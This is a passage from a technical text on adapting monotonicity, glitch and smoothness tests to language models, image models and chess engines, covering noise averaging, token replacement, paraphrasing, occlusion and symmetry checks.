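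Computing C also requires the model's weights, and it measures distance between embeddings rather than between incomes. A tester who can only query the model can apply second differences to the lender's template instead, but noise inflates the result. If each score has an independent random error with variance σ², every squared second difference grows by 6σ² on average. With the spread in the example above, noise would add about 0.020 to the sum of squared second differences over seven incomes, while the sums for the real curves of applicants A and C are 0.030 and 0.011. Averaging 20 runs at each income reduces the noise's contribution to 0.001.

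### Replacing words, image regions and readings

Most words have no order, so a tester can only swap them for others and see how much the output changes. In *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) replace each token with its nearest neighbours in embedding space, sample several answers for each version and compare them with answers to the original. In one of their examples, legal advice depended on the person's name. This method measures how much the model relies on single words, but it can't provide a response curve, because there are no intermediate values between two tokens and a token's nearest neighbour in embedding space may still mean something quite different.

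A tester can also paraphrase longer passages, but the result depends heavily on which passage they pick. Fluri and colleagues tested a model that predicts whether a court case involves a human-rights violation. Paraphrasing a random fact changed the model's decision only when the case was already close to the cut-off. When they paraphrased the fact with the highest attention weight, half of the "no violation" predictions flipped, compared with 7% of the "violation" predictions. Finding that fact required access to the model's internals, so a tester who can only query the model would have to try each fact in turn.

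A tester can cover a region of an image with grey or blur it and record how the output changes. This gives an attribution for each region, but a grey square may be very unlike the training data, and a different fill can give different attributions. A monotonicity test needs a property that can increase or decrease, such as the size of a tumour. The tester then needs edited or generated images in which only that property changes, and a reversal in the output may come from the editing.

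Exact symmetries avoid this problem where they exist. In chess positions without pawns or castling, rotating or mirroring the board does not change who should win. Fluri and colleagues applied these changes to 200,000 positions and evaluated them with Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any human. Its evaluation, on a scale from −1 to 1, changed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. These differences are errors, because the program gives repeatable outputs in this set-up.

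When the input is a series of readings, the tester can raise one reading, raise all of them or change the overall shape. Raising one alone can create a spike that never occurs in practice. In the earlier credit-exposure example, the choice among these methods changed the violation rate by a factor of four.

### Which tests carry over

The definition of monotonicity applies to any input that contains a quantity whose expected effect on the output has a known direction. If the output is random, the definition applies to its average. Random sampling still bounds the violation rate if the tester samples prompts like those in use, but each pair of prompts needs enough runs to make a missed reversal unlikely.

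The definition of a glitch also applies to language models, but the tree-search method doesn't, because they have no list of thresholds to search. Noise is an even bigger problem for glitch tests than for monotonicity tests. If three successive scores on a curve differ only by chance, the second is the highest or lowest two-thirds of the time, so unaveraged curves will be full of false glitches.

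A tester can apply a smoothness test to a language model by computing second differences as a number in the prompt changes, but a pass threshold chosen for a tabular model has no particular meaning for a language model. Gradients at the embeddings measure how the output responds to small changes in the embedding vectors, not to changes in the number.

The shares used to measure concentration also depend on how the tester divides the text or image and what replaces each part. The evidence that a high top share predicts failure came mainly from one type of boosted tree and was weaker for other models, so any cut-off needs to be validated again. A simpler test is to remove each document or paragraph in turn and count how many decisions change.

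A lender whose data is already in a table can avoid most of these difficulties by having the language model write a decision tree instead of making the predictions itself, as Yakushev and colleagues did with GPT-5. The tree is an ordinary tabular model with repeatable outputs, so the original tests apply to it unchanged.
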